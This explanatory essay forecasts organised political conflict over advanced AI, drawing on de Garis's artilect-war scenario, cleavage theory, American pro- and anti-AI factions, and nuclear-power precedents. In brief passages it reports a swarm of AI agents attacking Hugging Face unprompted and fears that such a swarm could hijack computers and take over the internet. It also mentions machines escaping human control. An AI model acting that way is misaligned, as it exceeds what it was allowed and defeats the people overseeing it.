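# Forecasting organised political conflict over advanced AI

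## What would count as an organised political conflict over AI?

Some people want companies and governments to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems quickly, for the sake of wealth, science, medicine or military strength. Others want them to slow down, accept restrictions or stop, for reasons ranging from lost jobs to human extinction. Political scientists have long studied how political disagreements like this one do or do not produce factions, meaning people and organisations that act together in politics for a shared aim, within one party or across several. If lasting factions form over AI, or if some of their members turn to violence, governments will have to regulate the technology under very different conditions from today's.

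### De Garis's forecast

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who spent his career trying to build artificial brains, made one of the earliest forecasts of such a conflict, and still the most extreme. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989 and published in 1990, he predicted that the main political question of the coming century would be whether humans or "artilects" (artificial intellects far above the human level) should be the dominant species. He expected new ideological factions on the scale of capitalism and communism. "Cosmists" would want artilects to evolve freely, while "Terras" (later "Terrans") would resist them whatever the consequences, fearing for humanity's survival. The best-known version of the forecast is in his 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, which predicts a war late in the 21st century that kills billions.

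De Garis's short paper *The Artilect War*, which condenses the book, describes how the conflict develops. Household robots and other brain-like products improve every year, until their owners begin to ask how clever the machines should become. As the gap with human intelligence narrows, the argument grows bitter and political parties form. Alarm then turns to panic, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn robot factories. The Terrans believe they must act before artilects are strong enough to defeat them, so they seize control of a world government and begin to exterminate the Cosmists, who have anticipated the attack and armed themselves.

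Each step depends on an assumption that de Garis could not prove. The machines must improve slowly enough for the public to watch them and take sides. In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, he conceded that the debate would become irrelevant if machines could redesign themselves and escape human control within seconds. He thought this unlikely for about fifty years but said he might be wrong. He also thought rising capability would not be enough by itself, because people would grudgingly accept smarter machines until a disaster, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots escaping control, turned them against the industry.

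The two sides' values must also be beyond compromise. De Garis argued that they would be, because the question of whether to build artilects has only two answers and each side would see the other's as monstrous. As evidence, he cited the votes he held at the end of his lectures. He had expected about 10% of listeners to be Cosmists, but the split usually fell between 40/60 and 60/40. However, people who come to hear a talk about godlike machines are a poor sample of the public, and voting in a lecture hall doesn't commit them to anything. De Garis also reported that most listeners were deeply ambivalent, as was he, a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. People who feel this torn seem unlikely to be preparing for war. Others also saw room for coexistence. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, contrasted de Garis's scenario with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who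 thought the machines might move into space and leave the Earth alone, at least for a time.

The first strike is the weakest step in de Garis's argument. It requires a side that is afraid, believes it is running out of time, has the means to attack and cannot get what it wants by law. But in the 2001 draft, the Terrans mostly do get what they want by law. De Garis expected a majority to side with them, the United Nations to attempt a ban on machines above a safe level of intelligence, and probably every country to adopt Terran policies eventually. War follows only because determined Cosmists evade the ban, perhaps from a secret asteroid colony, with weapons to match Earth's. He labelled this part speculation. He estimated the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), which at most indicates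 how large a major war would be if one broke out.

A forecast that requires several steps in sequence is also less likely than any one of those steps. If each of four steps had a 50% chance once the one before it had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in sixteen chance. The early steps could still happen without the later ones, and they would matter a good deal.

### Four outcomes that need separate forecasts

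De Garis conflated four things that political scientists measure separately: a gap in opinion, party sorting, a durable cleavage and political violence. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, suggests that such things are only loosely related. Of the five dimensions of opinion it covers, only social liberalism combines wide disagreement, high importance to the public and a clear division between parties.

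A gap in opinion exists when people hold clearly different views. De Garis's audiences, for example, divided almost evenly over artilects, but the split produced no party, movement or assassin.

Party sorting means that supporters of each party come to hold that party's position on an issue. It can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose two parties have 50 voters each, and in each party 25 favour AI and 25 oppose it. If voters switch parties until everyone who favours AI is in one party and everyone who opposes it is in the other, the parties disagree completely even though public opinion has not changed. Researchers measure sorting as the share of the variation in opinion that party support explains, which rises from zero to 100% in this example. Sorting need not last. American voters' ratings of the economy are heavily sorted by party, but the two parties' supporters swap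 positions when the presidency changes hands.

A cleavage is a lasting political division that joins a social group, a shared identity and organisations that represent both. The Netherlands had a very deep one for close to a century without going to war over it. *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967) describes a society divided into Catholic, orthodox Protestant and secular "pillars", each with a network of associations designed to keep its members loyal and apart from the others. A cleavage can also exist without party sorting. Lipset and Rokkan note that the division between town and country rarely produced opposing parties in France, Italy and Spain.

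Political violence is the use or threat of force against people or property for a political aim. A single person can commit it. Between 1978 and 1995, the American mathematician Ted Kaczynski killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial technology. No party or social group backed him, and most Americans had no grievance against technology that he could inflame.

### What makes a division last

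Much of the research on cleavages starts from Lipset and Rokkan, who traced the party systems of Western Europe to four old conflicts. The building of nation-states set central governments against outlying regions and against the churches. The Industrial Revolution set landowners against industrialists, and workers against employers. Lipset and Rokkan stressed that such conflicts become party divisions only if somebody organises them and the electoral rules and possible alliances make doing so worthwhile.

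They also placed conflicts on a scale that suits AI fairly well. At one end, people quarrel over wages, prices or debts and can settle by bargaining. At the other, they quarrel over moral right and "the interpretation of history and human destiny", and treat opponents as enemies. A dispute about redundancy pay for workers whom AI replaces belongs near the bargaining end, while De Garis's war belongs at the other extreme. Conflicts can move along the scale. Class hostility brought several European countries close to civil war in the 1920s and 1930s, then softened after 1945, partly because workers' parties had gained a place in government.

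The usual definition of a cleavage comes from Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair, who in 1990 named three elements: a basis in social structure, a set of values that gives the group a sense of identity, and organisations such as unions, churches or parties. In *Cleavages, social and political*, Bartolini (2011) argues that cleavages last because people's social position, beliefs and behaviour are closely connected. An opinion about AI without these ties can fade when news coverage moves on.

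Crulli and Emanuele (2025), in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, turned the three elements into survey questions and asked them in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They asked about eight conflicts, none of them over AI, but their questions would need little change to cover it.

| Element | Question for the public | What would count as a pass |
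|---|---|---|
| Social group | Where do you stand between building advanced AI fast and forbidding it, and how important is this conflict to you? | On at least one side, more than half rate its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and some occupation, level of education, faith or region makes up a clearly larger share of that side than of the population |
| Identity | How much do you have in common, in identity, values and interests, with people on your side? | On at least one side, more than half answer 6 or more out of 10 |
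| Organisation | Which party is most credible in representing your side? | On at least one side, more people name parties of one family (green or conservative, say) than answer "none", and the link survives several elections |

The words "clearly" and "survives several elections" make this stricter than the original. Crulli and Emanuele accept any surplus of the expected social group, even the 0.4 percentage point surplus of production workers in the conflict between workers and employers. A single survey also cannot show that a division lasts.

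Crulli and Emanuele use the term "latent cleavage" for a conflict that meets the tests of social group and identity but not the test of organisation. In their data, 59% of respondents sided with rural areas against cities, and 69% of those people identified with their side, but their most common answer about parties was that none was credible. Opponents of AI could likewise become a large group with a shared identity but no party to represent them.

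Identity may be the hardest requirement for a conflict over AI to meet. A translator who has lost clients and a farmer who objects to a new power line may both oppose the industry without feeling that they belong together. Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues (2024), in *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, treat identity as the link between people's social position and the parties they choose. They asked 10,000 people in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom how close they felt to 17 social groups. "Cosmopolitans" and people who are down-to-earth and rooted to home were among the groups that best separated new-left voters from far-right voters. A conflict over AI could draw on identities like these, which would make it a new issue within an old cleavage. Under Crulli and Emanuele's rule, two conflicts count as one when the same social groups and parties line up on both.

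Some scholars set a lower bar. Hooghe and Marks, in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, argue that a new cleavage can arise without ready-made organisations or close-knit groups, so long as a party draws heavily and durably on one part of society. Their Party Cleavage Index is the group's share of the party's voters, *C*, minus its share of all voters, *S*. The value of *C* follows from the size of the group, the proportion of the group that votes for the party (*A*) and the party's share of the total vote (*V*):

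*C* = *S* × *A* / *V*

Suppose a hypothetical anti-AI party wins 20% of the vote. If office workers are 30% of the electorate and 30% of them vote for it, they make up 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.2, or 45%, of its voters, and the index is 15 points. The index is easy to calculate and to compare across decades. But a party could score highly even if its voters felt no common identity, so the three-part test is the better guide to whether a division over AI would outlast the politicians who first exploited it.

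### How a disagreement gains force

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Most people in a country may distrust AI while hardly anyone bases their vote on it. When *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked Americans which issue would most affect their choice of president, the questionnaire listed ten issues and "other", and AI was not on the list. The omission suggests that AI had low salience, though it reflects the researchers' expectations rather than voters' answers.

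Issue polarization occurs when opinions on an issue move towards opposite extremes. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side, however far apart the two sides' opinions are. The same questionnaire measures feelings with a "thermometer", on which respondents rate Republicans and Democrats from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). A study of polarization over AI would have to use ratings of AI's supporters and opponents instead, because ratings of the parties would only measure existing partisan hostility.

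Mobilization turns opinion into joint action such as campaigning, voting, protest or strikes, and it does not follow automatically from concern. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which found widespread pessimism about jobs and considerable willingness to sign petitions. Showing people competing political accounts of AI's economic effects moved their policy preferences in the direction of the argument, but it also made them less willing to act and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Signing a petition takes little effort, and one experiment cannot show what years of campaigning would do. Still, the result counts against the idea that more intense political argument over AI necessarily leads to protest.

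An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader from which followers learn their side's position. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few American leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. That could change quickly. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* raises the possibility that a politician who campaigns on AI will come to dominate one of the parties, as Donald Trump did with trade.

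A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If three of twenty earlier disputes over technology had become party divisions, the base rate would be 15%, and a forecaster could start there and adjust for whatever is unusual about AI. Forecasters would then disagree mostly about which cases are comparable.

### What "pro" and "anti" conceal

People have opinions about several different AI issues, and their opinion on one is a poor guide to the rest. Someone may use a chatbot every day but fight a planned local data center because of its noise or electricity use. Someone else may welcome current AI in hospitals and schools but want a ban on superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human. De Garis asked his audiences only one yes-or-no question, about godlike machines.

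De Garis held a version of that last view. In the 2001 draft he wrote that it would be premature to stop research, since robots could do boring and dangerous work for decades before they threatened anyone, and he imagined people asking for a limit that would keep machines useful but not too clever. His definitions make anyone who wants such a limit a Terran, even someone who owns many robots. "Cosmist" is just as narrow a label, since it means someone who would risk human extinction to create artilects. That is a much stranger position than wanting new medicines soon or wanting one's country to stay ahead of a rival.

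The groups active today, from technology investors to labour unions and campaigners against extinction risk, differ over which of these questions they care about. The existing parties do not divide neatly over them either. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI cuts across American party lines, with Democrats still having a left-populist wing and Republicans a cosmopolitan one. A coalition against data centers might therefore win a local vote but break up over a proposal to halt frontier research. If a poll reports only how many people are "for" or "against" AI, a forecaster cannot tell from it which of those fights the respondents would join.

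## Who is organised on each side, and what do they want?

Organisations' positions are easier to identify than poll respondents', because organisations publish their demands and some have to disclose their donors. Hardly any campaign simply for "more AI" or "less AI". One wants a federal law that overrides state laws, another wants a clause in a film contract, and another wants a treaty with China. A forecaster can use such demands to work out who could satisfy a group and who might join it.

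### Who wants fast development

The richest political group on this side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These US committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The network began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. It promised to elect "pro-innovation candidates" and fight efforts to unduly constrain or delay AI development, according to its launch statement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

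The founders designed the network to work in both parties. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, runs a consultancy that serves senior Republicans in Congress. The other, Josh Vlasto, was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. One affiliate, American Mission, backs Republicans. According to Citation Needed, a website that tracks the industry's political spending, another affiliate, Think Big, concentrates on Democrats, and a third, Build American AI, is a "dark money" group, which need not name its donors. In May 2026 the network endorsed three Democrats, and Vlasto told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he wanted a broad coalition free of "extremes".

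Leading the Future wants some regulation, since it asks its candidates to pass a national framework for AI. The dispute is over what such a law would do to the states' own laws. According to Citation Needed, American Mission chiefly seeks federal rules that would override stronger state protections. AFTF, a smaller advocacy group, also wants one national policy and "not fifty distinct and contradictory ones", and praised President Trump's proposed framework for that reason. These groups want the federal government to decide, but that leaves open how safe AI would have to be, because a national law could be stricter than any state's or contain almost nothing.

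The White House is the most powerful supporter of fast AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes its record. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight, and six months later his administration published a plan to accelerate innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. An order of June 2026 let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review. Yet in the same month the administration used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Trump aims to stay ahead of China, and he will interfere with a company when he thinks national security requires it.

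The Data Center Coalition, the trade association for companies that build and run data centers, has narrower aims. Its members, who include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, need building permits, grid connections and favourable state taxes. The companies would still need these if Congress banned superintelligence, because data centers also store photographs and process payments.

Some Democrats want rapid development too. The *Innovation Agenda* of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrists in the House of Representatives, presents AI as a route to cheaper healthcare, lower energy bills and better jobs. The Chamber of Progress, a centre-left coalition with corporate partners in the technology industry, published a report arguing that the Biden administration's hostility to technology companies had lost the party working-class voters and young men. The political scientist Kyle Saunders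 considers this a minority view among Democratic policy specialists and warns that the report serves its funders' interests.

### The split on the American right

Republicans are less united behind Trump's AI policy than his control of the party suggests. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts them into three camps.

The Republican sceptics come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the party. They include Senator Josh Hawley, the governors of Florida and Utah, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who warns of "technofeudalism". They want to limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data center construction. They are vaguer about jobs, since Republicans don't usually tell employers how to run their businesses. Many of them draw on Christian social thought and welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI and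 other technology. They also remember the factory closures from the 1980s to the 2000s, and expect AI to hurt other workers in the same way.

The techno-optimists are the smallest camp, but they have the most money and the best access to the president. They include Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him. They expect AI to cure diseases and transform the economy, and they see competition with China as a cold war that the United States could lose because of regulation.

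Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. They favour business and growth, know little about AI policy and usually vote with the optimists. When constituents complain about data centres, these Republicans ask the owners to pay more for electricity but decline to support tighter restrictions. According to The American Conservative, sustained voter anger could push some of them towards the sceptics, but the optimists will probably keep the upper hand because they have momentum and the sceptics have no clear programme.

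Some issues divide allies within the same camp. Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to China. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* calls for American leadership over China but puts the American people first wherever their interests differ from Big Tech's. Saunders notes in *AIPolitics 19* that the investor Peter Thiel has said he worries that Vice President JD Vance, whose campaigns he funded, is "too close to the pope".

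### Workers, the populist left and local residents

Unions have the most practical demands of any group that wants restrictions. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike for months, partly over AI. The writers won a ban on studios crediting AI as an author or forcing writers to use it, and the actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves. These disputes are at the bargaining end of Lipset and Rokkan's scale because a studio can settle them.

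In 2025 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on new data centers, a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. According to Saunders, Sanders objects to the displacement of workers, while Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, object to the concentration of corporate power. Breaking up the largest AI companies would please Khan's supporters, but the smaller companies that resulted could still replace just as many workers.

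Khan and Hawley also sound alike and agree across party lines on whom to blame, but they have little legislation in common. Khan's commission went to court against mergers, whereas Hawley's bills have dealt with the legal immunity of online platforms and a ban on TikTok. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, is one attempt to build a more solid coalition. Miller (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics*, reports that it started with $5 million, mainly from individual technology workers and labour unions.

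Local opponents of data centers object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and profits that go elsewhere. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed half the city council over a data center, and residents of rural Virginia and Georgia are fighting other projects. Saunders observes that this backlash has so far been stronger in rural, Republican places than among educated Democrats. A developer can often end such a dispute by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. The campaigns would slow AI only if so many places refused data centers that companies ran out of sites.

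### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Some criticism of the pace of AI development comes from within the industry. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that progress had sped up so much since the summer that it might outrun people's ability to control the systems. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

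Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify that everyone complies. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting the training of models.

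Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call by Anthropic's head to slow AI development, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), and the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that former president Barack Obama and former vice president Kamala Harris called for public oversight.

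Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' fears "a hoax". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. Huang, who has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown, sided with Trump. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. In his view, a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

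Sacks has a point about motives, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a lead in the race to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same facts from the opposite side. He agrees that the race is dangerous, and for that reason he doesn't want the winner to set its pace. But Sacks's remedy doesn't answer Amodei's argument. Amodei wants rules that bind everyone because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to competitors, which keep advancing the frontier.

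The labels fit badly. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive supported a slowdown while the president was a founding backer of Leading the Future, which exists partly to prevent delay.

The immediate result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were now taking responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI introduced products meant to make its AI more independent, so the signatures alone are weak evidence that anyone had slowed down.

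### Safer frontier AI, or none

Amodei's proposal also exposed a division among people who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some want companies to build it more carefully, while others want nobody to build it, at least for now.

Public First belongs with the first group. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set it up to elect candidates who favour safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to make them safe. StopAI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban and practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

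Most of these people once supported the same statement. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined many of their critics in signing a single sentence that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the heads of the American frontier companies signed a second statement, in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

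Those who would keep building argue that AI will arrive anyway, so it matters who builds it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits would be lost, and he thinks safe development is possible. He believes a careful company in the lead can get others to adopt better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. Opponents reply that any company can justify itself this way, and that a careful company still adds to the competition. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

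The two sides disagree more about two practical questions than about how much danger there is. The first is whether anyone can learn to control a superintelligence by building systems that approach it, and the second is whether governments could enforce a halt. On the first, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now says that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. On the second, a verified treaty with China would remove much of his case against a pause, though not his concern about lost benefits.

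People who want to stop AI development have often accused the other camp of preferring voluntary promises to binding law. That charge has been harder to make since November, when Amodei outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In the short run, Public First and PauseAI could support the same bill. They would split once it passed, because Public First could then declare success.

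Alliances with national conservatives pose a similar difficulty for PauseAI, because it needs a treaty with China and politicians who distrust international institutions are unlikely to push for one. A group that wants a purely American ban can work with national conservatives easily.

### Does AI divide the elite but not the voters?

Saunders offers the clearest account of how these factions fit into American politics. In his account, the main line between the parties now separates educated "cosmopolitans" from "populists". Because AI cuts across that line, there are four groups:

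| | Wants AI restricted | Wants AI developed fast |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic side | Sanders, Warren, Khan, large unions | Chamber of Progress, the investor Reid Hoffman, California's governor Gavin Newsom |
| Republican side | Hawley, Bannon | Andreessen, Sacks, Vance, Musk |

Saunders says the map "describes elite factional sorting, not voter behavior at scale". He uses "elite" to mean donors, political staff and policy specialists. He thinks the Republican supporters of AI in this group are better coordinated than the Democratic ones because they share donors and have direct access to the administration.

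Saunders's map rests on his judgement of where people stand, and some people's positions change. Musk, for example, signalled support for a slowdown in September. Saunders places Alex Bores, a New York legislator who proposed paying the public an "AI dividend", among the Democrats who favour AI. Yet according to Wikipedia's *Leading the Future*, Bores was targeted by Think Big, the Democratic affiliate of Leading the Future. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law. The map has no obvious square for someone who wants both to share the profits of AI and to regulate its developers.

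The economist Arnold Kling objects in *Comments on Kyle Saunders* that AI matters politically only to the most committed college-educated Democrats, whose degrees it threatens to devalue. Even for them, he says, opposition to AI is one item in an "Omnicause" that also includes opposition to Trump, to immigration enforcement and to Israel. He predicts that anyone who speaks in favour of AI at the 2028 Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall", while Republicans would listen politely to either side.

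Saunders largely accepts this as a description of voters today, and notes that he wrote much the same months earlier. He defends only the claim about elites, but sees two ways the conflict could spread to voters. Rising unemployment that people clearly blamed on AI could turn educated Democrats' anxiety into anger, and disputes over electricity bills could have a similar effect on the right. He says that if either happens and voters still don't divide over AI within one or two election cycles, he will have mistaken a quarrel among donors for something larger.

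The evidence so far supports Saunders over Kling on elites, since endorsements, petitions and rival funding groups already exist. Kling is probably right that most voters have more pressing concerns, but he gives no data to show that the issue is confined to educated Democrats, and the residents of Festus don't fit his account. Even if voters absorb the issue into their existing loyalties, it could still become bitter. It would then harden the division between the parties, and the four groups would shrink to two.

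### Which groups could last ten years?

The table compares the main groups by their members, money and likelihood of lasting. That likelihood is a judgement, because most of the groups are too new to have a track record.

| Group | Members | Money | Chance of still campaigning on AI in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Donors and staff, no mass membership | More than $140 million raised by April 2026 | Fair, if its few large donors still need it |
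| Data center companies | Businesses | Ample | Good, on permits, power and taxes |
| Public First | No mass membership | At least $20 million, from one company | Fair, but exposed to Anthropic's fortunes |
| PauseAI and StopAI | Volunteers | Little | Uncertain |
| Unions | Millions | Regular dues | Good, as one cause among many |
| Churches | Many millions | Regular donations | Good, as one cause among many |
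| Local opponents | Residents near a site | Little | Poor for any one group once its dispute ends |

No group clearly has all three and also treats AI as its main purpose. Leading the Future could outspend every group on the other side, but it has no social base. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that all of the $25 million its main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. If they lost interest, Leading the Future would have no members to carry on. PauseAI has committed people but little money to pay them.

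Unions and churches are the strongest candidates to sustain a political conflict over AI, since organisations like them sustained the old European cleavages. The Service Employees International Union has about two million members. But a union that wins retraining and severance pay may lose interest in superintelligence, and a bishop who condemns chatbots for children may have no opinion on limits on computing power. Much would depend on whether they kept campaigning on AI after winning their first concessions.

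Individual politicians are a weaker foundation. Trump's second term ends in January 2029, Sanders is 85, and neither has an obvious successor who cares as much about AI. Neither party has claimed the issue either. A poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it, so a conflict over AI would probably fail Crulli and Emanuele's test of organisation for now.

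American electoral rules make it hard for a new party to fill that gap, so these groups compete for influence inside the two main parties. A party that opposed advanced AI and won 6% of the national vote would probably win no seats in the United States, but it would enter parliament in Germany or the Netherlands.

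## Why did some earlier technologies divide politics for decades and others not?

West Germany is an example of a small party gaining influence under such rules. In March 1983 the Greens, who grew partly out of the campaign against nuclear power, won 5.6% of the vote and 27 seats in the federal parliament. By 2002 they were the junior partner in government and helped pass a law to close the country's reactors. The last three shut down in April 2023. French opponents of nuclear power also marched in their tens of thousands in the 1970s, but France still built more than fifty reactors.

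Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, climate policy and nanotechnology are useful comparisons for AI. The main points to compare are who was made worse off, whether parties took opposite sides, whether the organisations lasted and how the dispute ended. Climate change isn't a technology, but the argument over it resembles the one over AI because in both, some people want governments to restrict a profitable industry because of a danger that most of the public cannot observe directly.

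### Nuclear power: one technology, four outcomes

West Germany, Sweden, Austria, Denmark and Italy all began with optimistic interest in nuclear power, according to Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*. Opposition came later, starting where companies proposed to build plants. People near a plant would live with the risk of an accident, while the whole country would use the electricity. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) lists the local conditions that predicted early protest: whether the area already had polluting industry, how people had settled the countryside, whether the community received money for accepting the plant, and how secretly local leaders had made the decision. Disputes over data centers have similar features, so many may occur without a national party emerging.

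The West German campaign became national after February 1975, when winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. The utility never built the reactor. But opponents had no large party to vote for, because the Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Christian Democrats all supported nuclear power. Activists ran their own lists of candidates in local and state elections from 1977, and in January 1980 many of them joined with other groups to found the Greens. The new party won only 1.5% in that year's federal election, but protests against new American missiles helped it pass the 5% threshold in 1983. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Social Democrats also backed a phase-out. The Christian Democrats did not do so until 2011, when Angela Merkel's government, which had just extended the reactors' lives, decided to phase out nuclear power after the accident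 at Fukushima.

The German Greens mattered most in the years between nuclear accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened people in many countries, but in Germany a party with members, public funding and seats was ready to demand legislation. The party had survived because nuclear power was only one of the issues it campaigned on.

In Sweden, an existing party, the Centre Party, campaigned against nuclear power. It had begun as a farmers' party, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976. His coalition broke up over nuclear power two years later. In a referendum in March 1980, all three options on the ballot promised an eventual phase-out, and parliament then set a deadline of 2010. Later governments closed some reactors but dropped the deadline, and by the 2020s parties of the right were campaigning for new ones. Holmberg and Hedberg (2013), in *Energy Opinion Compared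 Across Time and Space*, found that opponents and supporters of nuclear power also tended to differ on the problems of nuclear waste, so the wider disagreement had extended even to fairly technical questions.

French opponents of nuclear power hoped for help from the Socialists, who won power in 1981. The new government cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany but continued with most of the programme. It also allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, but Kitschelt notes that regional bodies could overrule the results. Meanwhile, the government and the electricity company threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

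Americans who opposed nuclear power could object at licensing hearings, sue, or lobby state regulators. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. One of the plant's two planned reactors opened in 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt, and the other never opened. Rising costs, slower growth in demand for electricity, and stricter rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably did at least as much as protest to stop new construction. Democrats were less supportive of nuclear power than Republicans, but neither party made it a test of loyalty. In 2024, the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors.

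### Open and closed political systems

Kitschelt wanted to know why movements with the same aim behaved so differently in these four countries. The industrial and official interests behind nuclear power were very similar in all four early in the debate, so he looked at political institutions. He asked how easily new demands could enter politics through parties, legislatures and consultation with interest groups. He also asked how well a government could carry out its decisions, given the powers of courts, regions and private companies.

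| | Government can carry out its plans | Courts, regions or companies can obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| New groups get a hearing easily | Sweden: opponents worked through parties and a referendum, and policy changed | United States: opponents used hearings and lawsuits, and construction stalled |
| New groups struggle to get a hearing | France: opponents turned to mass demonstrations and won little | West Germany: opponents demonstrated, occupied sites and sued, and construction stalled |

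In this account, the openness of political institutions determines a movement's tactics. Activists will lobby, petition and sue if they can get a hearing, and protest in the streets if they can't. The government's ability to act determines the results. Kitschelt counted three kinds of result: procedural gains, such as a new right to take part in decisions; substantive gains, meaning changes in policy; and structural effects, meaning changes to the political system. He expected structural effects where institutions were closed, because frustrated activists would attack the system or try to enter it. The German Greens are an example.

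Frustrated activists in France also founded a national green party, in 1984. But France elects its parliament by majority voting in single-member districts, and the party won no seats there until it made a pact with the Socialists in 1997. Electoral rules therefore affect whether a new party survives, even where closed institutions may have created demand for it.

Kitschelt found some support for his argument in the student movements of the late 1960s, which were also more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. This suggests that the pattern came from differences between the countries rather than from nuclear power. However, the anti-nuclear groups recruited some of their members from the student movements, so the two cases are hardly independent.

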